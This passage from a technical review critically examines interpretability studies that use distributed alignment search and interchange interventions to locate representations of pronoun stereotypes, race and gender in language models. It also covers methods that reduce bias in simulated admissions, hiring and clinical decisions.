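| DAS | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 62 (74) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) |
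| Mask on autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Its advantage is greatest for the position of the correct option, where the swap has to separate the position from the letter. If the source's correct option is fourth, the model should answer with the letter of the base's fourth option, whatever letter was correct in the source. Copying the whole activation tends to copy the source's letter too, so it scores 100% for the letter but only 68% for the position. The continent task also needs a selective swap, because half of the base prompts ask about a different attribute of the city, and the answers to those prompts must stay the same.

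DAS does not always score highest. For the carried 1 in Gemma-2-2B, it scored 35% at its best layer, compared with 44% for a mask on principal components, though Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results on this task to be at chance. None of the tasks involves stereotypes. The closest is probably the continent task, since the model associates a city in the prompt with a continent, much as it associates an occupation with a default pronoun.

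Later methods have matched or beaten DAS on parts of the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's method, which adds non-linear steps to DAS. In Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version of this method raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for a city's continent and from 64% to 79% for its country, but the score for the carried 1 stayed at 65%. These gains need further checks, because a flexible non-linear map may find variables that the model does not contain.

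*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions and describes how activations vary within each. It beat DAS on the continent task and came within two points of it on the other city attributes in Llama-3.1-8B. Muratore and Mathis matched DAS with the same amount of data and training, but took the expected answers from the language model instead of an explicit causal model. DAS remains a strong method and a common baseline, but it no longer has a clear lead.

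### What a DAS score depends on

Even with the same method and language model, the score can change with the hypothesized causal model. Wu and colleagues tested four causal models of the price task, all of which would answer every question correctly. The best score was 0.90 for the one that checks whether the price is above the lower bound, 0.86 for the one that checks both bounds, 0.72 for the one that stores the two bounds as a single interval, and 0.70 for the one based on the price's distance from the midpoint.

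The score also depends on the language model. For the carried 1, the best DAS score was 65% in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models split numbers into tokens, since only Llama treats a multi-digit number as one token. A difference in IIA between two language models may likewise reflect how they process text rather than how strongly they encode a stereotype.

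The training pairs determine which variables DAS can distinguish. If every occupation with the default "she" were in health care and every occupation with the default "he" were not, a direction for health care would fit the labels as well as one for gender. Testing on different material can expose such errors. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prompts with one price range and tested it on another, and the best IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. This suggests that the rotation captured something more general than the training prices.

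The training loss also affects which part is found. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the label becomes more probable, so training favours directions with a very large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with copying the entire activation just before the output, which has the same effect as replacing the whole input. On short movie reviews, a single direction from DAS shifted Qwen2.5-0.5B's log odds between "terrible" and "great" three times as far as the full copy did. This can happen when the rest of the activation shifts the output in the opposite direction. Training the direction to match the effect of the full copy removed most of the excess. This difference often doesn't show up in IIA, because both swaps can produce the predicted word.

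Even a perfect score does not show what the subspace stores. *Finding Alignments* tested whether BERT represents the relation between two words, such as the fact that "dog" implies "mammal". A subspace in layer 9 had an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so it stored the two words rather than their relation. A subspace for stereotypes could also score well if it stored the occupation instead, because copying "nurse" into the technician sentence would make the model use its default pronoun for nurses, "she".

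## The stereotype score in a study of occupations and pronouns

Trinley and colleagues apply IIA to the technician and 59 other occupations to learn why a language model gives a person the wrong pronoun after the text has supplied the right one. Their stereotype scores range from moderate to nearly perfect. These scores are hard to interpret as evidence that a subspace encodes a stereotype, because the labels used to calculate them vary very little in some models and the swaps may leave the stereotype unchanged.

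### The pronoun task

The texts come from RUFF, a dataset from *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) for testing whether models reuse a pronoun correctly. Each text first introduces a person by occupation and pronoun, such as an accountant who had a big meal, "so her stomach was full". Up to five distractor sentences then describe a second person with a different pronoun. The final sentence returns to the accountant and has a blank where the pronoun belongs.

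Gautam and colleagues wrote 180 final sentences, one for each of 60 occupations in each of three grammatical cases. They combined these with generic sentences about hunger, sleep and mood to build the full texts. Two people filled in the blanks of 600 texts, and each was right 99.8% of the time. Language models did much worse. Across 37 model variants, a single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

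The wrong answers already give some evidence about the cause. Gautam and colleagues call an error a distraction if the model repeats the other person's pronoun, and a bias error if it gives the pronoun it prefers when shown only the final sentence. They excluded cases where these two pronouns are the same, because the output doesn't show which error occurred. In the remaining cases, the two kinds made up 74–93% of errors, and distraction was more common for most models. In decoder-only models, which process text left to right and include nearly all current chat models, the share of distraction errors rose with each added distractor.

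Gautam and colleagues point out that RUFF also contains a shortcut, because the first pronoun in the text is always the correct one. A model that copied this pronoun would get every text right without connecting it to the accountant.

Trinley and colleagues study ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their texts have either no distractor or one, and the only pronouns they use are "he", "she" and "they", each a single token. The prompt is a multiple-choice question that lists the three pronouns in random order. Average accuracy across the ten models falls from 79% without a distractor to 58% with one. Guessing would give 33%. Gemma-2-9B drops from 94% to 80%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 83% to 51%.

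Trinley and colleagues caution that such templates may not represent ordinary writing, and that languages with more grammatical gender might work differently. Some evidence supports the second concern. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) built a version of the dataset in German, where nouns and articles also mark gender. Distractors still lowered accuracy a great deal, but the models did about equally well with masculine and feminine pronouns. Trinley and colleagues' study also leaves out models trained to reason in steps. Gautam (2026) compared six such models with their original versions and found significant gains on English pronoun tasks, although Mewes and colleagues describe the reasoning models' accuracy on this task as barely above chance.

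### Three hypotheses and three sets of pairs

Suppose a text calls the technician "they", then calls a customer "she", and then leaves a blank for the technician. Llama-3.1-8B's default pronoun for technicians is "he". Each of the three hypotheses predicts a different answer:

- Under group binding, the model joins the occupation and its pronoun into a representation of one person and retrieves the pronoun when the occupation reappears. It answers "they".
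- Under recency, the model repeats the last pronoun and answers "she".
- Under the stereotype hypothesis, the model looks up its default for the occupation and answers "he".

Trinley and colleagues write each hypothesis as a separate causal model. To test them, they built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 examples each, meant to separate the hypotheses in pairs: group binding from recency, group binding from stereotype, and recency from stereotype. That is also the number of RUFF texts with one distractor, three pronouns and a single grammatical case (60 occupations × 10 introductions × 3 pronouns × 4 distractor sentences × 2 remaining pronouns), so each set probably uses every such text once.

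A single set that separated all three hypotheses would have been better, but each pair in it would need four possible answers, one for each hypothesis and one for a swap that has no effect. The study had only three pronouns. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) did not have this limit in *Mixing Mechanisms* because they studied lists of people and the things they love. In the base text of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source text, the pairs are rearranged and the question is about Ann, who is now second in the list and loves pie.

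Each possible outcome of the swap produces a different word. A model that retrieves by position answers "jam", the second item in the base text. A model that looks up Ann answers "ale", and one that follows a direct pointer to the source's answer gives "pie". A model that the swap did not affect answers "tea".

Because there are only three pronouns, some outcomes must share one, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that no single set therefore works for all the hypotheses. Their three sets reduce the confusion between hypotheses, but a set that separates two hypotheses can still fail to separate one of them from a swap with no effect.

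### The scores

To test the stereotype hypothesis, Trinley and colleagues used a variant of IIA in which the counterfactual label is the model's own default pronoun for the source occupation. They used Boundless DAS to look for the subspace at the last token of the prompt. They searched the layers of each model, and the stereotype score at the best layer ranged from 0.60 for OLMo-2-1B to 0.90 for Gemma-2-9B.

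Trinley and colleagues then fully trained a separate rotation at the best layer for each hypothesis on each set, which gives nine rotations per model. The stereotype scores for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, and stereotype was the dominant subspace in that model. In OLMo-2-13B, group binding had the lowest score of the three hypotheses. They conclude that group binding, recency and stereotype are all present at once, in subspaces at various depths of the network.

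In a transfer test, Trinley and colleagues applied a subspace trained for one hypothesis to another. The stereotype and group-binding subspaces overlapped, while the recency subspace stayed distinct. They attribute the overlap to a shared way of copying, in which the model retrieves a pronoun linked to an occupation, whether the link comes from the context (group binding) or from training (stereotype).

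### A mixture of the three

A high score for one hypothesis leaves open how much it contributes when the others disagree with it. Trinley and colleagues therefore fitted a small model that combines all three, an approach they took from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For each swap, let *g*, *r* and *s* be the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. The mixture gives each pronoun *a* a score:

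score(*a*) = *w*_G · 1[*a* = *g*] + *w*_R[*r*] · 1[*a* = *r*] + *w*_S[*s*] · 1[*a* = *s*]

Group binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for each of the three pronouns, which makes seven weights. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In an invented example, *g* is "they" with a weight of 0.5, *r* is "she" with a weight of 1, and *s* is "he" with a weight of 2. The mixture then predicts "he" with a probability of 63%, "she" with 23% and "they" with 14%.

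Trinley and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon similarity to compare these predictions with the models' actual probabilities. The similarity is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The full mixture scored between 0.915 and 0.995. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Language model | Full mixture | Without group binding | Without recency | Without stereotype | Group binding only |
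|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |

In eight of the ten models, the fit is worst when both recency and stereotype are left out. Trinley and colleagues infer that models rely mainly on these two shortcuts and that group binding adds little, or even adds noise. The inference about noise is doubtful because the full mixture can reproduce any smaller one by setting some weights to zero, so with its best weights it cannot fit the same data worse. If OLMo-2-13B scores 0.975 without group binding and 0.953 with it, either the fit does not carry over to new data or training did not find the best weights.

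Trinley and colleagues also describe the result as accounting for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, but these figures measure how similar the mixture's probabilities are to the model's, not the share of answers it predicts. With three possible answers, a mixture that always gives each pronoun one third scores 0.54 against a model that gives one pronoun all the probability. Against a model that gives the pronouns 60%, 30% and 10%, the same guess scores 0.92. With 20 possible answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 0.94 to 0.96 for their full mixture and 0.44 to 0.57 for a uniform guess, and this gap makes their fit persuasive. Trinley and colleagues' table of similarities doesn't include a uniform guess, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.915 in Qwen2.5-7B is due to the three hypotheses. The drop to 0.700 with group binding alone does suggest that the other two terms contribute substantially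 to the fit.

The mixture also cannot confirm the subspaces that DAS found, because its data come from swaps of the whole activation at a chosen layer, without any rotation. The fit would be just as good if every subspace were wrong. A good fit does support the view that the three predictions, suitably weighted, describe how the output responds to such swaps. Trinley and colleagues add that some other single mechanism might explain the models' answers equally well, though it would probably be harder to interpret.

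### The attention heads

In their last experiment, Trinley and colleagues look for the components that do the copying. They build on work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that some attention heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues assume that group binding and stereotype both depend on concept copying, and that recency depends on token copying.

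To find concept-copying heads, the researchers ran each model on a text that introduces the technician as "he" and then the customer as "she". They copied the output of one head at a time into a run on the same sentences in the opposite order, and measured how much the probability of "he" rose. They ranked the heads using 50 examples. On a different 50, they set the top heads' outputs to zero, one head after another.

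| Language model | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In the first four models, a few heads clearly matter for the answer. Llama-3.1-8B loses no more accuracy than it does with random heads, so its copying is probably spread across more heads.

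The heads that matter for predicting the pronoun may not encode a stereotype. In the printed example, the context calls the technician "he", which is also the default for technicians in five of these six models. The models could therefore predict "he" through either group binding or a stereotype, and losing that prediction doesn't show which one the heads contributed to. The link between these heads and stereotypes depends on the assumption about concept copying and on the overlap of the subspaces.

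The results for token copying are less clear. Trinley and colleagues found no distinct group of heads for it, and in OLMo-2-1B they had to switch off 72 heads to lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44. Switching off 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22, more than half as much. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. They take this as a sign of competition, in which the model finds the right pronoun once a head that repeats the last one is switched off.

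That reading is plausible, but the published description of the test does not quite fit it. In the printed example, the text that supplies the head outputs ends with the technician's "he", while the test tracks the probability of the customer's "she". A head that copies the last pronoun would lower that probability, so a search for heads that raise it should miss that head. The paper may have swapped the two texts by mistake. Two of the published changes in accuracy also do not match the figures beside them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a rise from 0.48 to 0.76 as 0.40 instead of 0.28, and for OLMo-2-7B it reports a fall from 0.34 to 0.08 as 0.36 instead of 0.26.

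### How much the labels vary

The stereotype score depends on the table of default pronouns, which Trinley and colleagues publish for all ten models. The counts below are calculated from that table for seven of the models. The fifth column gives the score of an intervention that always produces the model's most common default, assuming all occupations are equally frequent. The last column gives the share of ordered pairs of different occupations in which the two defaults differ. Only these pairs can show whether a swap transfers the stereotype.

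| Language model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Score for one constant answer | Pairs with different defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5 | 55 | 0 | 0.92 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49 | 11 | 0 | 0.82 | 30% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 48 | 12 | 0 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 20 | 6 | 0.57 | 57% |

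In Qwen2.5-7B, nurse is the only occupation whose default pronoun isn't "he". An intervention that made the model write "he" every time would score 0.98, and the published scores are 0.95 to 1.00. A score in most of that range is therefore no evidence that the subspace distinguishes one occupation from another. A score of 1.00 would be slightly better evidence. In an evenly balanced evaluation set of 2,880 examples, 48 would involve nurses, and the model would have to write "she" on at least 34 of them for the score to round to 1.00.

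Gemma-2-9B has the highest score in the layer search, 0.90, but always answering "he" would score 0.82. A hypothetical score of 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B would be a larger improvement over a constant answer than Gemma's 0.90. Ranking models by their stereotype scores therefore partly ranks them by how one-sided their defaults are.

OLMo-2-1B does not fit this explanation neatly. Its default is "he" for all 60 occupations, so training rewarded "he" on every example, and always answering "he" would have scored 1.00. Yet its best layer scored only 0.60, the lowest of the ten. One-sided labels evidently do not guarantee a high score. A swap can only combine what is already present in the base and source runs, so it cannot force a particular word, and OLMo-2-1B often answers "she" in context.

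The published accuracies allow a rough check of how much the swaps changed the output. On texts with one distractor, OLMo-2-1B is right 62.5% of the time when the answer is "he", 61.9% when it is "she" and 3.1% when it is "they". Even if all its errors on the "she" and "they" texts were "he", that pronoun would make up at most 66% of its answers. The model could therefore reach its score of 0.60 without any intervention. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives at most 84%, so a score of 0.95 or more requires swaps that change more answers to "he". Both limits assume that the texts in the diagnostic sets resemble those on which Trinley and colleagues measured accuracy.

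Qwen's scores suggest that a swap at the chosen location can make the model write "he" almost every time. But this is as consistent with a general preference for "he" as with a stereotype about each occupation. Such stereotypes should lead the model to use different pronouns for the nurse and the electrician in at least some cases.

The mixture model has the same weakness. In OLMo-2-1B, *s* is always "he", so the stereotype term adds a fixed bonus to "he" on every text and can't represent any difference between occupations. OLMo-2-1B also has the best fit of all the language models, 0.995, which falls to 0.983 without the stereotype term, so the term improves the fit there by capturing a lean towards one pronoun.

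A model's default pronoun for an occupation may be unstable. RUFF has only one final sentence for each occupation and grammatical case, and Gautam and colleagues warn that preferences without context can reflect the wording of the templates or the choice of occupations. In German, Mewes and colleagues ranked occupations by how often models wrongly gave them a masculine or feminine pronoun. Within the same model, the rankings for different grammatical cases were not significantly correlated. They note that stereotyping was weak in German, so English defaults could be steadier.

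Trinley and colleagues' tables raise doubts about English as well. OLMo-2-7B's default is "she" for 55 occupations, including engineers, firefighters and janitors. But in texts with one distractor, it is right 99% of the time when the answer is "he" and only 33% of the time when the answer is "she", which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for "she". Llama-3.1-8B's default is "they" for only six occupations, yet in the same texts it is right 97% of the time for "they", 33% for "he" and 24% for "she". The pronoun a model prefers in an isolated sentence seems to be a poor predictor of the one it falls back on in a longer text. A model that does stereotype could therefore get a low stereotype score because the label was wrong for longer texts.

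### Pairs in which the stereotype stays the same

A more basic problem is that the base and source texts are about the same occupation in the examples that Trinley and colleagues print. This works for group binding, because the technician can be "he" in one text and "she" in the other, and the swap should carry the new pronoun across. But the stereotype variable depends only on the occupation, so if both texts are about a technician, it has the same value in both, and the swap in the causal model replaces "he" with "he".

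If all the pairs in the diagnostic sets follow this pattern, none is impactful for the stereotype hypothesis, because no swap changes the causal model's output. The label is then the default pronoun for the base occupation. A match shows that the model gave its default answer after part of its activation changed, but not that this part holds the stereotype, because the stereotype is also present, with the same value, in everything the swap left unchanged.

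Training could then select the wrong part of the activation. Suppose the model writes the pronoun with the highest of three numbers: the evidence from context for "she", the evidence from context for "they", and the strength of the default "he" for technicians. The base text calls the technician "she" and the source text uses "they". The label in both cases is "he".

| Part swapped | Context: "she" | Context: "they" | Default: "he" | Answer | Match |
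|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | she | no |
| Whole activation | 0 | 3 | 1 | they | no |
| Default for technicians | 3 | 0 | 1 | she | no |
| Context evidence for "she" | 0 | 0 | 1 | he | yes |

The third row swaps the part that holds the stereotype, but this changes nothing because the source and base have the same value there. The only successful swap removes the context's information about the technician, so the model falls back on the default. Training for the highest agreement would choose that direction, and its score would appear in the results as evidence for a stereotype subspace. The model in this example does have a stereotype and use it, but the method finds the direction that holds the information from the context instead.

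This could also explain why the stereotype and group-binding subspaces overlap. A group-binding swap succeeds by replacing the pronoun that the context gave to the technician. If a stereotype swap succeeds by weakening that same pronoun, both swaps should involve the same directions. The overlap would then come from the pairs and would not require a shared way of copying stereotypes and context.

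The choice of layers adds to the doubt. In the table for the mixture model, the layer selected for the stereotype is layer 0 in both Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B. Every prompt ends with the same token, so before any attention, the activation at that token is the same for every text and swapping it has no effect. Even after the first layer, attention has had only one chance to bring in information about the occupation. If layer 0 was the best layer for the stereotype, a swap that did almost nothing scored as well as any other, as expected if the labels never change. However, the layers given in the paper's text and tables do not always agree, so the zeros could be errors.

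A better test would copy activations from a prompt about one occupation into a prompt about another, as the examples used to explain the score do with a nurse and a technician. It would report results only for pairs of occupations with different default pronouns. Llama-3.1-8B would suit this test best because 2,008 of its 3,540 ordered pairs of different occupations qualify. Qwen2.5-7B has only 118 qualifying pairs, all involving the nurse, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about other occupations. OLMo-2-1B has no qualifying pairs.

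## Studies that swap race or gender

Researchers can vary race or gender by changing a name or a noun such as "man", so the base and source inputs differ in the variable under test. A successful interchange intervention then shows that the model uses information about a person's group. A stereotype also requires an association between that group and another attribute, such as being a weak applicant or being at risk of depression. Most of the studies below apply IIA to the demographic attribute and measure the association separately, from the model's outputs.

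### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan gave their invented applications to Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. Gemma's admissions prompt contains the applicant's name and qualifications and the name of one of 20 universities. It also includes an instruction to be very selective because the university accepts only 1% of applicants, but Gemma admitted more than half of them. The hiring prompt names one of 40 jobs and lists the applicant's years of experience, degree and referrals from current employees.

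The prompts use 100 names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). ChatGPT generated the Asian names, and many of them, such as Haruto and Ngoc, also suggest a nationality or first language.

Gemma admitted White applicants at 1.26 times the rate of Black applicants, and Llama hired Asian applicants at 1.6 times the rate of White applicants. These ratios are poor estimates of the models' general bias, because Nguyen and Tan deliberately looked for prompts that produced a racial gap. With other wordings, the models accepted everyone, rejected everyone or showed no bias. Llama accepted nearly all applicants when the prompt described them in running text, so Nguyen and Tan used bulleted lists in its prompts.

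### The scores for race

As in the example of Connor and Lakesha, the label is the model's answer to the base applicant's profile under the source applicant's name. In one printed pair, the base applicant, Scott, applies to Harvard with an average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters, and Gemma answers "Yes". The source applicant, Deandre, applies to Northwestern with an average of 1.61, no clubs and one letter. When Deandre's name replaces Scott's on the Harvard application, Gemma answers "No", which becomes the label. The interchange intervention succeeds if it also changes Gemma's answer to the original application, under Scott's name, to "No".

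This pair doesn't separate race from qualifications well, because a swap that carried over Deandre's 1.61 average would probably also produce a "No". The other printed pair is a better test. Gustavo has an average of 3.69, seven clubs and three letters, and Gemma rejects him but would accept the same application under the name Mei. Mei's own application has an average of 1.73, two clubs and no letters, so a swap that copied those qualifications would be unlikely to change Gemma's answer to "Yes".

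Nguyen and Tan searched for the subspace with Boundless DAS and balanced the labels, so chance is about 50%. At many layers and tokens the score stayed at chance. It reached 66% at the last token of the name and was higher at the last token of the prompt:

| Model | Task | Best layer | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Admissions | 10 | 85% |
| Gemma 2B | Hiring | 12 | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Admissions and hiring | 24–25 | 72% or 74% |

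The paper gives Llama's score as 72% in the main text and 74% in an appendix. For Gemma's admissions decisions, the score at the final token rose slowly to about 54% at layer 5 and then quickly to 85% at layer 10. Nguyen and Tan infer that the model begins to gather information about race around layer 5. They suspect that scores at the name are lower partly because names differ in length, so the same token position can hold part of the name in one prompt and something else in the other.

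Nguyen and Tan point out that whatever affects the answer must reach the final token. A successful swap there may therefore transfer something other than race. By layer 10, the model could have reduced the name to a small shift towards "Yes" or "No", and swapping that shift would match the labels as well as swapping the applicant's race would. The 66% score at the name is lower, but it is better evidence that the model derives something from the name itself.

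The subspaces had 500 or 1,000 dimensions. Three dimensions are enough to give four groups distinct average positions, and 500 is roughly a quarter of the dimensions in Gemma's activation, so subspaces of this size could hold much more than race. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better because they interfered less with the rest of the activation, but they needed more training examples.

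### Using the subspace to reduce bias

Nguyen and Tan then changed the same subspaces to make the decisions fairer. If *P* is the projection onto the race subspace, *h* the activation and *h̄* the average activation over all four groups, the two interventions are:

race averaging: *h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h* + *P**h̄*

race projection: *h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h*

Race averaging gives every applicant the same typical value inside the subspace, while race projection sets that part to zero.

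The BiasScore summarises the differences in acceptance between the groups, and lower is better. It depends on more than the four overall acceptance rates. After race averaging in Gemma's hiring decisions, these rates are within 1.5 points of each other and the BiasScore is 5.31. After race projection in admissions, they are up to 3.25 points apart, but the BiasScore is only 2.60. The score probably also reflects gaps at particular universities or in particular jobs, which can cancel out in the overall rates.

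| Model and task | Intervention | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | None | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Gemma, admissions | Race averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Gemma, hiring | None | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| Gemma, hiring | Race averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
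| Llama, admissions | None | 14.20 | 56.00% | 51.25% | 51.50% | 50.50% |
| Llama, admissions | Race averaging | 9.58 | 50.00% | 52.75% | 54.75% | 56.00% |
| Llama, hiring | None | 26.79 | 83.00% | 65.75% | 78.75% | 50.00% |
| Llama, hiring | Race averaging | 37.84 | 19.75% | 68.75% | 54.50% | 84.50% |

For Gemma, race averaging cut the BiasScore by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, and the average acceptance rate rose by 5.0 and 2.3 points, respectively. Averaging the whole activation instead of the subspace barely improved the BiasScore in admissions (11.94) and made it much worse in hiring (29.30). This is good evidence that the subspace holds information specific to the gap between the groups.

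In Llama, the intervention overcorrected. White applicants had the lowest hiring rate before it and by far the highest afterwards, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to about 20%. If the subspace held only race, giving everyone the same value should have made the groups' hiring rates similar. Nguyen and Tan attribute the weaker results to Llama's weaker representation of race, as reflected in its lower IIA. A milder reversal occurs in Llama's admissions decisions and in Gemma's, where Black applicants end up about 5 points ahead of White applicants. These reversals may be noise. All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 applications per group, and a 5-point gap could easily arise by chance with independent samples of that size.

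Race projection lowered Gemma's admissions BiasScore to 2.60, further than averaging did. In hiring, it made both models reject every applicant. This produced a perfect BiasScore of 0.00, so the score means little without the acceptance rates. Projection sets the race component to zero, a value the model may never compute for a real applicant, while averaging keeps it within the range the model does compute.

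### Whether a race subspace transfers

If a subspace represents race in general, it should also work on decisions other than the ones used to find it. Nguyen and Tan tested this with Gemma by changing the task, the prompt format, or whether race was suggested by a person's name or stated. They tested each change in both directions. The table gives the BiasScore, with the change in the average acceptance rate in brackets. The random intervention removes a subspace chosen at random.

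| Subspace found on | Applied to | No intervention | Race averaging | Random subspace removed | Whole activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 13.32 (−36.8) | 10.87 (+1.1) |
| Running text | Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Bulleted list | Running text | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 11.99 (−42.3) | 7.31 (+4.8) |
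| Race suggested | Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |
| Race stated | Race suggested | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 17.36 (−9.9) | 20.71 (−37.2) |

Nguyen and Tan count the transfer from admissions to hiring as a success because it cut the BiasScore by 63%. But removing a random subspace cut the score by 46% with a similar change in acceptance, so most of the reduction didn't require a subspace for race. The transfer from running text to a list failed because Gemma then rejected almost every applicant. The transfer from a list to running text worked moderately well, and Nguyen and Tan find this asymmetry puzzling.

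The paper describes the change to a list as seemingly innocuous, but the printed list prompt also gives an acceptance rate of 20% instead of 1% and words the instructions differently. The failure shows that the subspace is sensitive to some difference between the prompts, which may not be the format.

The test with stated race is more revealing because race affected the decision in the opposite direction from the test with names. When the prompt indicated race only through a name, Gemma admitted White applicants at the highest rate, 62%. When the prompt stated race and gave no name, Gemma admitted 18.75% of White applicants, compared with 57–71% for the other groups. A subspace that encoded only race could still transfer between these settings, but one that encoded how race shifts the answer towards "Yes" or "No" could not be expected to.

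IIA transferred less well than bias reduction. Swaps in the hiring subspace scored near chance on admissions, yet averaging the same subspace lowered the admissions BiasScore from 11.91 to 8.32. Nguyen and Tan explain that reducing bias is easier because it only requires disturbing part of the model's representation of race. A swap must replace one applicant's value with another's precisely enough for the later layers to process it normally. A fall in bias is therefore weaker evidence than a high IIA that a researcher has found the representation of race. In one transfer test on Llama, averaging race brought the BiasScore to zero because the model accepted every applicant.

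*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) provides similar evidence using a different method, pruning, which removes parts of the network. Pruning that reduced racial bias in financial decisions worked poorly for commercial transactions. The study concludes that language models represent racial bias only partly as a general concept and that the rest depends heavily on context.

### Race and gender in clinical text

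Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, also found race harder to isolate than gender, though they did not use IIA. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease, without specifying gender or race. The model described 98% of sarcoidosis patients as women, compared with about 64% in American studies, and 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian, compared with about 21%. These outputs reflect a stereotype because the model exaggerates the link between a disease and a group.

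To find where the model stores the patient's gender, they took the output of a feedforward network at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it to each position and layer of the disease prompt. They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the copy. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5, because the increase is half of the largest possible. The effect peaked at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18. For race, both layer 4 and layers 18–20 mattered, and changing several neighbouring layers at once worked better than changing one.

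Unlike the swaps behind IIA, some of these interventions multiply the copied activation. Copying the "Male" activation unchanged failed to change the patient's gender, but multiplying it by two or more changed it every time. An activation at double strength may not match any that the model computes from ordinary text, so the result shows that a direction can control gender, but not that the model normally uses it at that strength. Copying an activation from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into one about colon cancer raised the share of women from 8% to 96% without multiplication.

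The activations also worked outside medicine. Ahsan and colleagues took the activation from the word "prostate" and copied it, at five times its strength, into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". This changed the model's pronoun from feminine to masculine in 25 of 26 test sentences. The nurse sentence involves an occupational stereotype, but "prostate" implies a man by definition, so this activation encodes gender itself.

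They then used the method to measure how strongly the model associates gender with depression. They removed words for gender from 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, inserted the activation for "male" or "female", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. A similar test with race gave a difference of 8.25 points between Black and White patients. Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt instead gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The difference for race varied a lot between prompts (±5.8), so the two methods may agree on race, but doubling the activation could also have exaggerated the effect.

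### Gender from names

The simplest test of gender with IIA is in *pyvene*, a software paper by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024). Pythia-6.9B should continue the prompt "John walked because" with "he" and "Sarah walked because" with "she". The prompts used 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model chose the right pronoun every time. At each layer and token, Wu and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS and, for comparison, a linear probe. The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, while the swaps worked at far fewer locations, so the model encodes gender in places where the encoding has no effect on the answer.

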